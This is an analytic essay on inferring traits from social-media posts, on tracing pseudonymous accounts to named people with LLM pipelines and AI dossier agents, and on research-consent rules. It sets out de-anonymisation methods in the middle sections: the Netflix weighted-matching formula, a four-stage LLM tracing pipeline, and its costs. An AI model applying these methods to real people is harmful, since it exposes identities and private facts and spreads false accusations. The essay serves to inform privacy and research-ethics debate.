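The best personality results come from text other than online posts. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) used video diaries and recordings of people saying whatever was on their minds. Ratings by seven LLMs matched people's self-reports about as well as ratings by friends and relatives usually do, or better. The study had just over 160 participants and did not directly test friends or relatives against the LLMs, according to *Say what's on your mind*, a University of Michigan press release. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* found an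 average correlation of 0.42 between LLM ratings of mental-health symptoms and people's own reports, close to the usual figure for friends, family and clinicians. A person talking about her day for several minutes probably reveals more of her character than one arguing about a subway line, so these results can't be assumed to apply to slowkettle's comments.

Even rich text does not always allow accurate inference of traits. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of interviews with 518 people, averaging almost 3,000 words. Without fine-tuning, GPT-5 mini's predictions had correlations of between −0.09 and 0.16 with participants' trait scores. GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned on four-fifths of the participants and tested on the rest, had correlations of 0.72 for conscientiousness, 0.63 for agreeableness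 and −0.14 for openness.

The 0.72 looks like a breakthrough, but I would not expect it to hold for ordinary posts.

The held-out group had only about 100 people. The participants came from five earlier studies of groups including firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and students, and each study had asked different questions. If these groups differed in average conscientiousness, the model could have scored well partly by detecting who was a firefighter.

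Training generally improves accuracy. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that scores moved closer to self-reports the more researchers customised the model, and that zero-shot LLMs did worst. On Reddit, Gjurković's trained models reached correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for the Big Five. None of the results here from posts alone clearly beats the 0.43 correlation for openness that a 2013 study obtained from Facebook Likes.

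### Why demographics are easier

Correlations can be roughly converted to accuracy percentages. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of *r* means the model puts a person on the correct side of the average with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. For *r* = 0.3 this is about 60%, where random guessing would get 50%. GPT-4o's accuracy on sex is much higher, at 88.5%. Gjurković's models show the same gap on a single set of Reddit users, with correlations of up to 0.7 for age.

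Demographics are easier to infer than personality partly because a single remark can be enough to establish them. Slowkettle's mention of Standard Grades narrows her age to a few years, and an LLM trained on enough text about Scottish schools can make that inference. In the tests by Khan and colleagues, the system typically cited only about 3% of a user's comments as evidence for age or sex. No single comment can show whether Slowkettle is conscientious, because conscientiousness is a tendency across many situations, and she posts about only a few of them.

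Demographic clues also tend to recur across a user's comments. Khan and colleagues took 30 users whose traits the system had guessed correctly, deleted the comments it had cited and ran the system again. It was still right 73% of the time.

Personality is also harder to infer than age because questionnaire scores are noisier labels. With a test reliability of 0.42, even a perfect judge of openness could expect a correlation of only about 0.65 with the test scores. But noise can't explain most of the gap, because Marengo's correlations are still only 0.18 to 0.31 after correcting for it.

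Demographic differences also make personality harder to infer. Gjurković points out that young people use more slang and shorter sentences, which a model may mistake for impulsiveness, and that women may use more emotional words, which it may mistake for neuroticism. Some of a model's apparent accuracy on personality may therefore come from detecting age and gender.

### What a correlation of 0.4 says about one person

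Suppose a model's predictions of extraversion correlate with questionnaire scores at 0.4, near the top of what studies of posts have found. The model places the user slowkettle one standard deviation above average, higher than about 84% of users. Her expected questionnaire score is the correlation times the prediction, or only 0.4 standard deviations above average.

The uncertainty around that figure is √(1 − 0.4²), or about 0.92 standard deviations, only slightly less than the 1.0 without any prediction. In 95% of such cases, the real score will fall between −1.4 and +2.2. At the lower end she would be quieter than nine people in ten, and at the upper end among the most outgoing 2%. She has about a one in three chance of being below average.

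Predictions this weak are much more useful for choosing groups than for judging individuals. If an advertiser picks the tenth of users with the highest predicted extraversion, those users' average actual score is about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean. The advertiser will be wrong about many of them, but these errors matter little to an advertiser targeting a group.

### Rare traits

Accuracy figures are especially misleading for traits that few people have. Suppose 5% of a million users have an illness, and a classifier is right about 80% of those who have it and 80% of those who don't. It would flag 40,000 people who have the illness and 190,000 who don't.

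| | Have the illness | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40,000 | 190,000 | 230,000 |
| Not flagged | 10,000 | 760,000 | 770,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier finds 40,000 of the 50,000 people who are ill, so its recall is 80%. But it also flags 190,000 healthy people. Only 40,000 of the 230,000 people it flags are ill, so its precision is about 17%. A program that flagged nobody would classify 95% of users correctly but find none of the people who are ill.

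To make half of the flags correct while still finding 40,000 ill people, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about 4% of healthy users. Its operator could also raise the threshold to flag only the clearest cases, which usually improves precision but misses more ill people. Similarly, Gjurković's personality system, SIMPA, matches what users write to questionnaire statements and can leave a trait unscored if it finds too few matches.

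Kosinski's 2013 study reports how often its model ranked pairs of people correctly. Given one gay and one straight man, it did so 88% of the time. But in a population where most men are straight, far fewer than 88% of the men it picks out as gay could actually be gay.

### Uneven errors and unusual test subjects

Few of these studies check whether errors are equally large for different groups. Peters and Matz did, and found that GPT-4's errors were larger for men on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, and larger for women on extraversion. It ranked men against other men as accurately as it ranked women against other women, so the problem arises when someone compares men with women.

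GPT-4's scores exaggerated the gender gap in agreeableness. On the questionnaire, women in the sample scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher than men, a figure calculated from the published statistics. In GPT-4's scores, the gap was about 0.9. An employer who used those scores to shortlist agreeable applicants would turn away many men who would have been shortlisted on their questionnaire scores. The PANDORA team's gender classifier, by contrast, misclassified women more often than men.

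GPT-3.5 inferred openness and conscientiousness less accurately for older users, while GPT-4 showed no such difference. "Older" meant the older half of a sample with an average age of 24, so the result is weak evidence about people of 60. Wright's study did not test for differences by age, gender or race.

The people in the tests are also unlike most users. Peters and Matz required at least 200 status updates, all written by 2012. Three-quarters of Marengo's participants were women, and nearly three-quarters were between 18 and 25. Khan and colleagues could use only people who had displayed their age and sex in flairs, and those people may also reveal more about themselves in other ways. Accuracy is probably lower for private people who post twice a month, whom these samples don't represent.

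Researchers sometimes apply a model to a new population anyway. *Intersection of Big Five Personality Traits and Substance Use* trained a classifier on PANDORA and used it to score the personalities of Twitter users who wrote about drugs and alcohol. It justifies this by saying that both datasets come from social media. It describes the PANDORA scores as professionally labelled, although Reddit users had copied them from online tests. The classifier's ranking accuracy on Reddit data was about 80%, considerably better than Gjurković's correlations would suggest. Some of that accuracy could have come from recognising individual writers, if the same person's comments were in both the training and test data.

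### Accuracy as a defence

Inferring traits from posts can do harm even though the personality results are weak. Defenders of the practice can fairly say that a single stranger's guess about slowkettle's extraversion is nearly harmless, since it is little better than a coin toss. But strangers can often infer demographic traits correctly, and wrong guesses also do harm. Among the million users above, the 190,000 healthy people whom the classifier flagged have the most to fear from an insurer or employer who believes the result. They may never learn that they were on a list, and those who find out will still have the awkward task of proving that they don't have an illness. A weak correlation is also enough for an advertiser who targets the top tenth, or for a political campaign that wants to find anxious voters.

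Accuracy only answers the complaint that a profile is mistaken, though some argue that an accurate profile wrongs nobody because it is true. A person with a mistaken profile does have a complaint that a person with a correct one lacks, and if a company is going to sort people by age anyway, it should get their ages right. But a gay man who has told nobody, and who has carefully avoided Liking any gay page, is worse off with a model that is right about him than with one that is wrong. An accurate score also doesn't show that the trait is relevant. An employer with a perfect measure of mossyledger's neuroticism would still have to explain what it has to do with her job.

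## How a pseudonymous account is traced to a person

A prediction that mossyledger is neurotic can hurt her career only if somebody knows who mossyledger is. Her username is the main thing hiding her identity, and the researchers who put her in a dataset describe Reddit users as anonymous. But the username hides only her name, and anyone can still compare everything she has written under it with pages about named people.

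### Picking out one person without a name

A combination of ordinary facts often fits only one person. Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney, who showed that zip code, birth date and gender could single out 87% of Americans. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) describes how an attacker linked medical records to named people by matching a Massachusetts hospital database, which had no names, to a public voter list. In another case, outsiders worked out that a dataset of unnamed Facebook users came from Harvard.

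Suppose a stranger has worked out from mossyledger's comments that she lives in a city of 300,000 people, and also that she is a 27-year-old woman who teaches and keeps bees. The shares in this table are invented for illustration.

| Fact | Share of people it fits | Residents left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the city | | 300,000 |
| Woman | 50% | 150,000 |
| Aged 27 | 1.3% | 1,950 |
| Teacher | 2% | 39 |
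| Keeps bees | 1% | 0.39 |

None of these facts is very revealing alone, since the city would have 6,000 teachers and 3,000 beekeepers. But on average, only 0.39 other people would fit all of them, so the chance that Mossyledger is the only match is about *e*^(−0.39), or 68%.

Multiplying the shares assumes that the facts are independent, so that teachers are as common among 27-year-old women as among everyone else. They are probably more common, because children and pensioners don't teach and many teachers are women. If 5% of women her age teach, the expected number of other matches rises from 0.39 to about 1. Beekeepers may be less common among women her age, if the hobby mostly attracts older people. If only 0.2% of women her age keep bees, the number falls to about 0.2. Some facts also overlap, so a stranger who knows that she teaches learns little more from a comment about her long summer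 holiday.

The calculation also assumes that the facts are right. GPT-4's first guess about a Reddit user's trait was right 85% of the time in the study by Staab and colleagues. If a stranger guesses all five facts with that accuracy, and the errors are independent, all five are right only 44% of the time, so a stranger who requires every fact to match will often miss her.

To put a name to even a unique description, a stranger still needs a page that gives the name together with some of the same facts, such as a school's staff list or the results of a honey show. Chen and colleagues describe a student who posts a screenshot of an email accepting their first paper at a security conference, with the name blacked out. Another post mentions good food near campus, and the platform shows the city the student posted from, which has only one university. The conference publishes a list of accepted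 papers with their authors and universities, so anyone can look up the student's name.

A verbatim quotation is a stronger clue than any of these facts, because a web search for it can lead to the account. The searcher still lacks the writer's legal name but can now read everything else she has posted, including comments that a dataset left out. Paraphrasing defeats an exact search but probably helps less against newer systems, which search by meaning.

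### The Netflix study

Even without a sentence to search for, a stranger can identify someone from a rough idea of what they like, as Narayanan and Shmatikov, then at the University of Texas at Austin, showed. Netflix, at the time a DVD rental company, had published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Each subscriber had rated only a tiny share of the thousands of films, so for the vast majority of subscribers, nobody else in the dataset had a similar record.

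Their method gives every anonymous record a score for how well it fits what the attacker knows about the target. In the form that Lermen and colleagues reuse, the score is a sum over the films that the attacker knows about:

score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ, where *w*ᵢ = 1 / log(*c*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is 1 if the record has film *i* with a rating and date close to what the attacker knows, and 0 if it doesn't. The number *c*ᵢ is how many subscribers rated the film, so a match on an obscure film counts for more. With natural logarithms, a film that 100,000 people rated has a weight of about 0.09, and one that 50 people rated has a weight of about 0.26. Suppose the attacker knows that a colleague watched two of the popular films and three of the obscure ones. A record that matches both popular films scores 0.17. A record that matches one popular film and all three obscure ones scores 0.85,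 and is much more likely to be the colleague's.

Adding up the matches makes the method tolerant of mistakes. Narayanan and Shmatikov also describe a simpler rule that scores a record by its worst match, so a single misremembered date can rule out the right person. With a sum, the mistake removes only that film's weight from the score. They found that two to eight ratings were enough to identify a subscriber's record, even when the dates were off by up to 14 days and some of the ratings were completely wrong. The attacker must also be able to give no answer when no record stands out, because Netflix released the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers and the target might not be among them.

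Narayanan and Shmatikov tested the method on real people by taking ratings that users had posted publicly on the Internet Movie Database and finding the matching Netflix records. These records appeared to reveal the users' political preferences. A person who had publicly rated a few harmless films could therefore expose all the films she had rated privately. Privacy researchers had often divided data into identifying facts, such as a birth date, and sensitive facts, such as an illness. Narayanan and Shmatikov reject this division for data like film ratings, because any film the attacker knows a person has rated helps to identify that person.

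A Reddit history is similarly sparse, since most users post in a few of a huge number of subreddits. But most of what people reveal there is in sentences rather than in a table of ratings, and until recently a person needed many hours to turn those sentences into a table.

### Tracing with LLMs

Lermen and colleagues rebuilt the Netflix method around LLMs, in four stages:

1. Extract: an LLM reads a person's posts and summarises the details that could identify them, such as jobs, places and interests.
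2. Search: the system converts each summary into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and finds the closest summaries among thousands of candidates.
3. Reason: an LLM compares the closest candidates and picks one or none, and a stronger LLM may then check the choice.
4. Calibrate: the system gives each match a confidence score and reports only matches above a threshold.

In an invented example of the reasoning stage, a film fan rates a film 7 out of 10 and loves an actor's rooftop fight. One candidate rates the film 8 and praises its visuals, while another rates it 6 and praises the same actor in the same scene. Both ratings are equally close to 7, so a formula that compares only ratings can't distinguish the candidates, but an LLM can identify the second as the better match.

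In one test, the system started from 987 people's LinkedIn pages and looked for their accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A stalker who knows a person's name and wants to find her pseudonymous account would search in the same direction. The 987 people had linked their Hacker News accounts to their LinkedIn pages themselves, and the researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test.

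They then set the threshold so that 99% of the reported matches were right, and counted how many of the 987 people each method still found. The adapted Netflix method found 0.1% of them, and the LLM system found 45.1%. Searching by meaning alone found only 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from having an LLM reason about the shortlist.

In another experiment, an LLM agent received a description of an account's owner and searched the web for the person. It correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no name in the remaining cases. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

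| Test | People correctly matched | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users, web search | 226 of 338 (67%) | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit, web search | 13 of 25 (52%) | 72% |
| Job seekers on Reddit, web search | 9 of 36 (25%) | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists, web search | 9 of 33 (27%) | 82%, judged by hand |
| LinkedIn pages to Hacker News accounts | 45.1% of 987 | 99% |
| Two halves of a Reddit user's film comments | 2.8% of 9,781 | 99% |
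| Reddit comments before and after a one-year gap | About a third of 5,000 | 99% |

Lermen and colleagues warn that the Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and they probably write more freely about their work, so the 67% is best read as a result for people who take few precautions. The researchers argue that their rate of wrong matches should carry over to ordinary accounts even if the rate of correct ones doesn't, because a cautious system can decline to answer when it has little evidence. This is plausible but hard to check, since nobody has a list of the true owners of truly anonymous accounts.

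To get around this problem, the researchers also split the histories of individual Reddit users in two and asked the system to match the halves. In the film test, one half came from the largest film subreddit and the other from five smaller ones, and the system could use only what people had said about films. In the other test, the halves came from before and after a one-year gap and could include anything. The system did much better in this second test, which suggests that remarks about jobs, homes and hobbies identify people far better than their taste in films. Both tests may overstate the system's accuracy, because one person using one account will usually write more consistently than someone who keeps a separate account to avoid recognition.

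The scientists were a more realistic test in one respect, because they had not published their names alongside their words. Anthropic, an AI company, had released transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some details. The researchers ran their agent on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11 of them by matching project descriptions to published work, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. In an earlier study, Tianshi Li identified six of 24. Neither figure is certain, since only Anthropic and the scientists could confirm the matches.

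The scientists had agreed to an interview about AI, but presumably not to attempts to identify them. Lermen and colleagues published no names, and an ethics board at ETH Zurich had approved the study. The researchers also chose not to run the agent on truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit accounts. Such restraint matters because they identified nine of the scientists to show that others could.

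### Dossiers on volunteers

Someone who knows a person's name can find out much more about them. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) studied volunteers who agreed to have an AI agent investigate them. The agent writes a dossier from sources that anyone can query online. It matched professional investigators at answering intrusive questions about the volunteers' families, relationships and locations, at an eighteenth of the cost. Three of the researchers also worked on the Hacker News study, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence.

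Antipov's *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (2026) and 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), both press reports, give more detail about this comparison. Three investigators and the agent tried to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers. After about four hours, the investigators had answered 55% correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached 55% for $16 and 78% for $70. At 55%, the investigators cost about 18 times as much as the agent, consistent with the paper's figure. Antipov adds that the agent answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could.

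Seven people is a small sample, and the investigators had to work online. They could use paid databases and AI tools but could not interview anyone or visit places, as they would in an ordinary case. The result is good evidence that desk research has become cheap, but weaker evidence about whether an agent could replace an investigator who can also do interviews and visits.

The researchers also produced dossiers on about 140 volunteers, of whom 89 read theirs in full and answered a questionnaire. According to both press reports, the average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Volunteers rated accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. Paleka and colleagues report that volunteers thought a person would need a median of 30 hours to do the same work, which would cost about $2,160 at the investigators' average rate of $72 an hour. These time estimates were guesses, though,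 and volunteers who found their dossier dull or too upsetting may have been less likely to complete the questionnaire.

Some findings surprised the volunteers. The agent worked out one volunteer's home address from a family email domain that encoded the street and house number, and the volunteer wrote, "I don't think this is recorded anywhere on the internet". The agent connected another volunteer to their father, although neither had publicly mentioned the relationship, and exposed a third volunteer's affair by combining the dates of two relationships. The press reports say it also linked anonymous accounts to volunteers. The median volunteer found 11 items surprising. Both reports say about 80% of volunteers found at least one striking item, which Antipov describes as a fact they thought extremely hard to find and 爱范儿 describes as one that shocked them.

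The dossiers also contained mistakes, and about 97% of volunteers found at least one. In a closer check of 20 volunteers' dossiers, about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% could not be settled. These figures are compatible because a dossier with only 115 claims, each with a 3% chance of being wrong, would have a 97% chance of containing an error. In one case, the agent concluded that a Facebook account belonged to a volunteer's sister, when a family had made it for their cat. In another, it made an unfounded accusation that a volunteer had exaggerated their achievements.

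The volunteers' assessments suggested that about 13% of the false statements could do serious harm. At those rates, a dossier with 300 claims would have about nine false ones, roughly one of which could do serious harm. A reader who has confirmed a dozen facts in the dossier is likely to believe the harmful claim too.

### Where tracing fails

People who reveal little are hard to trace. In the film test by Lermen and colleagues, nearly half the users had only one film that they mentioned in both halves of their history. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of these users, compared with 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more films in both halves. A person who posts twice a month for ten years may reveal more than one who posts daily for a week.

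The kind of post also affects whether an account can be traced. The Reddit job seekers in the table had posted their LinkedIn pages to get advice on their CVs, but the agent found only a quarter of them once the researchers had removed the direct identifiers. Many of the job seekers had written about software work in general without naming an employer or project.

Tracing also fails when no public page connects a name to the same facts. Scientists are unusually exposed because their jobs require them to publish under their own names. A cleaner or a full-time carer may have no professional page, though a relative's photograph or a local newspaper may provide the connection. Lermen and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Alex Nyffenegger and others, in which LLMs often re-identified people from Wikipedia text but did poorly on anonymised court decisions.

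Finally, the person sought may not be among the candidates at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how this affects precision:

precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πW* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

In this formula, *π* is the share of targets who have a match among the candidates. Of those targets, the system matches a share *T* correctly and a share *W* to the wrong person. *F* is the share of targets without a match for whom the system still names someone.

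Suppose that *T* is 50%, *W* is 3% and *F* is 2%. If every target has a match, 94% of the names are right. Precision falls to 70% if one target in ten has a match, and to 20% if one in a hundred does. The system compares profiles equally well in all three cases. Precision falls because more targets have no match, and any name given for those targets is wrong. The rare-illness classifier in the previous section had the same problem.

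An attacker can make fewer wrong identifications by reporting only the most convincing matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, their system would still find about 9% of the people who could be matched, and 90% of the names it gave would be correct. To do this, it could name a wrong person for only about one in a million of the targets without a match. The estimate is uncertain because the researchers tested 5,000 such targets, far too few to measure a rate that low. Even if the system made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,700, and then nearly all the names it gave would be wrong.

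### Cost as a protection

Tracing an account used to be tedious, which protected people. Paleka and colleagues argue that the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation, and note that courts have treated this difficulty as a form of privacy. In 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Google to remove from its results a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt, although the notice was public. In American law, the same idea is known as practical obscurity.

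One objection is that this was never much protection. Data brokers already compiled profiles of millions of consumers, facial-search services had indexed photographs from across the web, and a skilled investigator could unmask an account if paid for the time. People with a personal motive could always do some of the work themselves. Mossyledger's former partner knows she is a 27-year-old teacher who keeps bees, and could probably find her account by reading a beekeeping subreddit for an evening.

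Cost still protected mossyledger from the much larger number of people who were only mildly curious about her, or who would have wanted to know something about everyone on a forum, even if it couldn't stop someone determined to identify her. Lermen and colleagues say that their system mostly uses clues a skilled investigator would also notice, and that the main change is the price. Only the dossier agent could answer 15 of the questions, which suggests that price isn't quite the only change, though the investigators might have answered some of them with more hours.

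A lower price matters most to someone with many targets. At $1 to $4 each, an attacker could try to trace 10,000 forum accounts for $10,000 to $40,000. Investigators who spent four hours on each account at $72 an hour would charge about $2.9 million. Anyone paying that much would need a reason to suspect a person before starting, whereas at the lower price a government or company can identify everyone first and look for a reason afterwards. A million full dossiers at $100 each would still cost $100 million, but many private individuals could afford one.

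If the Hacker News results held for those 10,000 accounts, the attacker would name the right person for 6,700 of them and the wrong person for about 740. Ordinary accounts are harder to trace, so both numbers are only illustrative. Each wrong name would belong to a real person who may never have visited the forum but would now appear to have written a stranger's posts about panic attacks or politics.

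Cheaper tracing can help victims identify people who use pseudonyms to harass or defraud them, since few victims could afford an investigator. Chen and colleagues present their profiling agent partly as a way for people to check what strangers could discover about them. Such a check is useful, but people may be unable to remove much of what they find. Chen and colleagues note that much of the revealing material comes from universities, employers and community groups, which often do not want to delete it.

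The fall in cost also affects data that researchers have already released. The PANDORA team relied on a rule that research without consent must not put participants' job prospects or reputations at risk. When the team described the dataset in 2020, identifying mossyledger would probably have taken someone many hours, and almost nobody had a reason to try. Someone may now be able to identify her from the same file for a few dollars.

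## Consent: research rules, terms of service and what users expect

PANDORA included Reddit users in its dataset without asking them. It defended this by citing a psychologists' ethics code, Reddit's User Agreement and an ethics board's approval. Such a defence may show that users agreed, or only that the researchers did not have to ask.

### What informed consent involves

Under the American Psychological Association (APA) rules reproduced in LibreTexts' *APA Code of Ethics*, psychologists who seek consent for a study must explain its purpose, length and procedures; the right to refuse or withdraw, and the consequences of doing so; the risks and benefits; the limits of confidentiality; any payment; and whom to contact. They must also give people a chance to ask questions.

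A researcher building PANDORA could have written to mossyledger: "We would like to copy all the comments you have posted since 2015, store them with your age, location and personality scores, and share the file with other researchers." She could have read that in a minute and said no. She received none of the information on the APA's list.

### The Common Rule

In the United States, federal agencies share a set of regulations on human research called the Common Rule. It applies to research that those agencies conduct or fund, so it does not bind a data broker or someone profiling a former partner. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 15 other departments and agencies revised it in 2017, partly to reduce the burden on investigators.

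The rule protects "human subjects". HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines a human subject as a living person about whom an investigator either gets information by intervening in their life or interacting with them, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates "identifiable private information". Someone who only downloads slowkettle's comments does not interact with her, so she is a human subject only if the information is private and identifiable.

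Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where a person can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording, or if the person provided it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it to stay out of public view, as with a medical record. Slowkettle's comment about the subway meets neither condition, but a trait that a researcher infers from it is a harder case. The revision added the word "generates" to a definition that had covered only information an investigator obtained. On a broad reading, a researcher who turns harmless comments into a probable diagnosis has generated private information. On a narrow reading, the diagnosis isn't private in the rule's sense, because Slowkettle never provided it and the behaviour behind it was public. The wording supports the narrow reading somewhat better, but an ethics board could defend either.

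Information is identifiable if the investigator knows who the person is or could "readily" find out. A committee that advises HHS pointed out in 2013 that no regulation defines "readily", and doubted that counting the clicks needed to reach a name would help define it. The committee left boards to judge when several harmless facts together identify someone. Tracing an account has become so much easier that a board could reasonably have called mossyledger's row unidentifiable in 2020 and identifiable today. The revised rule requires the agencies to reconsider what "identifiable" means at least every four years.

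### The exemptions

Even research on human subjects can be exempt from the rule's requirements, including consent. *Exempt research*, the Social Security Administration's copy of the shared text, has two relevant exemptions.

One exemption covers the observation of public behaviour. A study qualifies if researchers record the information so that nobody can readily identify the subjects, or if disclosing it would carry no reasonable risk of legal trouble or of damage to the subjects' finances, job prospects, education or reputation. If a study meets neither condition, an ethics board can still exempt it after a limited review.

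The other exemption covers "secondary research", which HHS describes as re-using information collected for some other activity. Reddit stores comments to run a discussion site, so a researcher who downloads them can plausibly claim to be re-using them. If the information is publicly available, this exemption has no condition about harm. A researcher whose spreadsheet lists slowkettle's username and her panic attacks might therefore qualify for it, even if the same spreadsheet fails the test for observing public behaviour.

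Secondary research on information that is not public can also be exempt if the researcher records it without identifiers, does not try to re-identify anyone and does not contact the subjects. A researcher who wrote to people to tell them about the study would lose this exemption.

None of this shows that users agreed, because the exemptions only set out when the government does not require researchers to ask. The 2013 committee thought that posts open to any registered user of a site should count as public, even if members wrongly believed otherwise, because such a belief isn't always reasonable. But it added that the duty to avoid harm might justify more caution than the regulations demand, since someone who misjudged the audience might not have posted had they known who could read it. It also asked researchers to respect the expectations of groups that work like Alcoholics Anonymous. Slowkettle's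 small support group for panic attacks would probably count as one, even though anyone could join.

If a study is not exempt, a board can still waive consent. The committee listed the conditions: the research must pose no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm subjects' rights and welfare, the study must be impracticable without the waiver, and researchers should inform subjects afterwards where appropriate. Minimal risk means a risk no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life. This standard is awkward for profiling because, if strangers can easily profile anyone, profiling becomes an ordinary risk of daily life and a study that does the same thing looks safer by comparison.

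### Ethics boards and the psychologists' code

Many American ethics boards conclude that public posts are outside their remit. In a survey about social media research, most of the board members and staff who responded said that collecting public data does not require informed consent. Few of several hundred published papers that used Twitter data mentioned ethics review. Researchers who work with online data also disagree about how to treat the people whose data they use. A board's decision that a project needs no review is weak evidence that the project is harmless, because the board may never have considered what the researchers planned to infer.

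Standard 8.05 of the APA's code, included in Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials*, is stricter than the federal exemption for public data. It allows archival research without consent only if the research would not reasonably be expected to cause distress or harm and meets the conditions that the PANDORA researchers cited, on confidentiality and the damage that disclosure could do. The standard separately lets psychologists skip consent where law or institutional regulations permit it, so they can still rely on the federal exemption.

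The archival conditions suit a study that reports how often extraverts use exclamation marks much better than they suit a shared file of verbatim comments like PANDORA's, because a reader can use the exact wording to find the account. Whether disclosure would damage a user's reputation also depends on what the comments contain, and nobody can check all 17.6 million by hand.

The American Psychological Association (APA) may tighten the rule. Its draft revision of the *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (APA, 2024) proposed that psychologists should not use archival data from open sources such as social media without the consent of the people who created it, if those people would not reasonably have understood that it could be used for research that a reasonable person would consider sensitive. The need for consent would then depend on what the writer of a post could have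 foreseen rather than on whether the post was public. A study of slang would probably be allowed without consent, but a study that predicts depression from comments about football probably would not, unless the users knew that such research was possible.

The draft is not in force. The Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) reported that the task force had received more than 2,650 comments and was preparing changes. The revision was still under way in 2026.

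### Terms of service

Reddit's User Agreement comes closest to actual agreement by users, because everyone with an account has accepted it. It stated that their comments would be public and available to other services. Twitter's privacy policy went further, stating in 2017 that the company passed public information to organisations such as universities and public health agencies, which analyse it for trends.

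These terms give fair warning that posts may be passed on to others, but they don't name a study, a researcher or a risk, and users can refuse only by not using the site. Few people read the terms, and those who do often can't understand them. A user who knew that universities look for trends in tweets could still be surprised to find that one had recorded a neuroticism score for her.

Terms can also restrict researchers. The 2013 committee thought that data should count as private if a site's terms prohibit research use. Someone who relies on a platform's terms as evidence of consent should therefore also follow the parts that restrict research, including the rules of individual communities. But following the terms doesn't always protect users. Twitter's rules for developers once required anyone displaying a tweet to show its exact wording and the username, so a researcher who obeyed them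 would have identified the writer.

### What Twitter users thought

In July 2016, researchers paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1.50 each to answer questions about the use of tweets in research. The main results come from 268 people who mostly used a public Twitter account. Their average age was 32, and 93% lived in the United States.

Most respondents (61%) did not know that researchers use tweets. About 43% believed that researchers may not use a tweet without the writer's permission. Of this group, 61% thought it would break researchers' ethical rules and 23% thought Twitter's terms forbade it. Both beliefs were wrong. Regardless of the actual rules, 65% of all respondents thought that researchers should need permission.

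But respondents were not hostile to research. Only 21% felt uncomfortable about the general idea of researchers using tweets, and 53% would say yes if a university researcher asked to use one of theirs. Another 14% would refuse, and the rest said it would depend. The details changed their answers a great deal:

| If researchers used your tweet and… | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| only a computer program analysed it | 17% |
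| they had none of your other profile information | 20% |
| they analysed it with millions of others | 21% |
| they quoted it without your username | 26% |
| a person read it | 37% |
| they analysed it with only a few dozen others | 47% |
| they told you afterwards | 50% |
| they also analysed your location and username | 55% |
| they quoted it with your username | 56% |
| you had deleted it | 64% |
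| they never told you | 67% |
| it came from your protected account | 75% |

Among respondents, 27% were uncomfortable with a study using one of their tweets, and 49% with a study using their entire Twitter history. Trait inference usually needs the entire history. Datasets like PANDORA also include location, keep the wording of posts and never notify users, all of which made respondents less comfortable. Of those surveyed, 57% said the study's topic could change how they felt. Some wanted to know whether the research would help people, while others worried about its politics or about looking bad. A separate study of monitoring depression through Twitter found that people were far more comfortable with tracking a population's health than with assessing individuals.

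The survey has limits. Mechanical Turk workers often take part in academic studies and may trust researchers more than other people do. Another 100 respondents, who mainly used protected accounts, gave less favourable answers throughout. The introduction to the questions mentioned that researchers usually don't tell the people whose tweets they use, which may have made respondents more indignant. People also often say in surveys that they care about privacy but then do little to protect it.

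Even so, the survey is good evidence against the claim that users agree by posting, since most didn't know the practice existed. It is weaker evidence that using tweets without permission is wrong, because a majority can be mistaken about ethics. Age, gender, education and heavy use of Twitter made no detectable difference to the answers, which suggests that researchers can't assume that younger or more active users mind less. Later work on American Facebook users argues that ethics boards could use such reactions as a guide to which data and uses are sensitive.

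### When people accept an inference

The Twitter survey was about tweets and did not mention inferred traits. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that read the past chats of 18 regular ChatGPT users and listed things that each user had not stated but an LLM could infer. Each participant rated about 12 of these inferences about themselves, for 215 in total.

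Participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was about 4 out of 5, and they rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 1.7 for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.2 for those that were intrusive but unsurprising. One woman did not dispute the inference that she might be socially isolated, but she had not expected the tool to be able to work it out from her chats.

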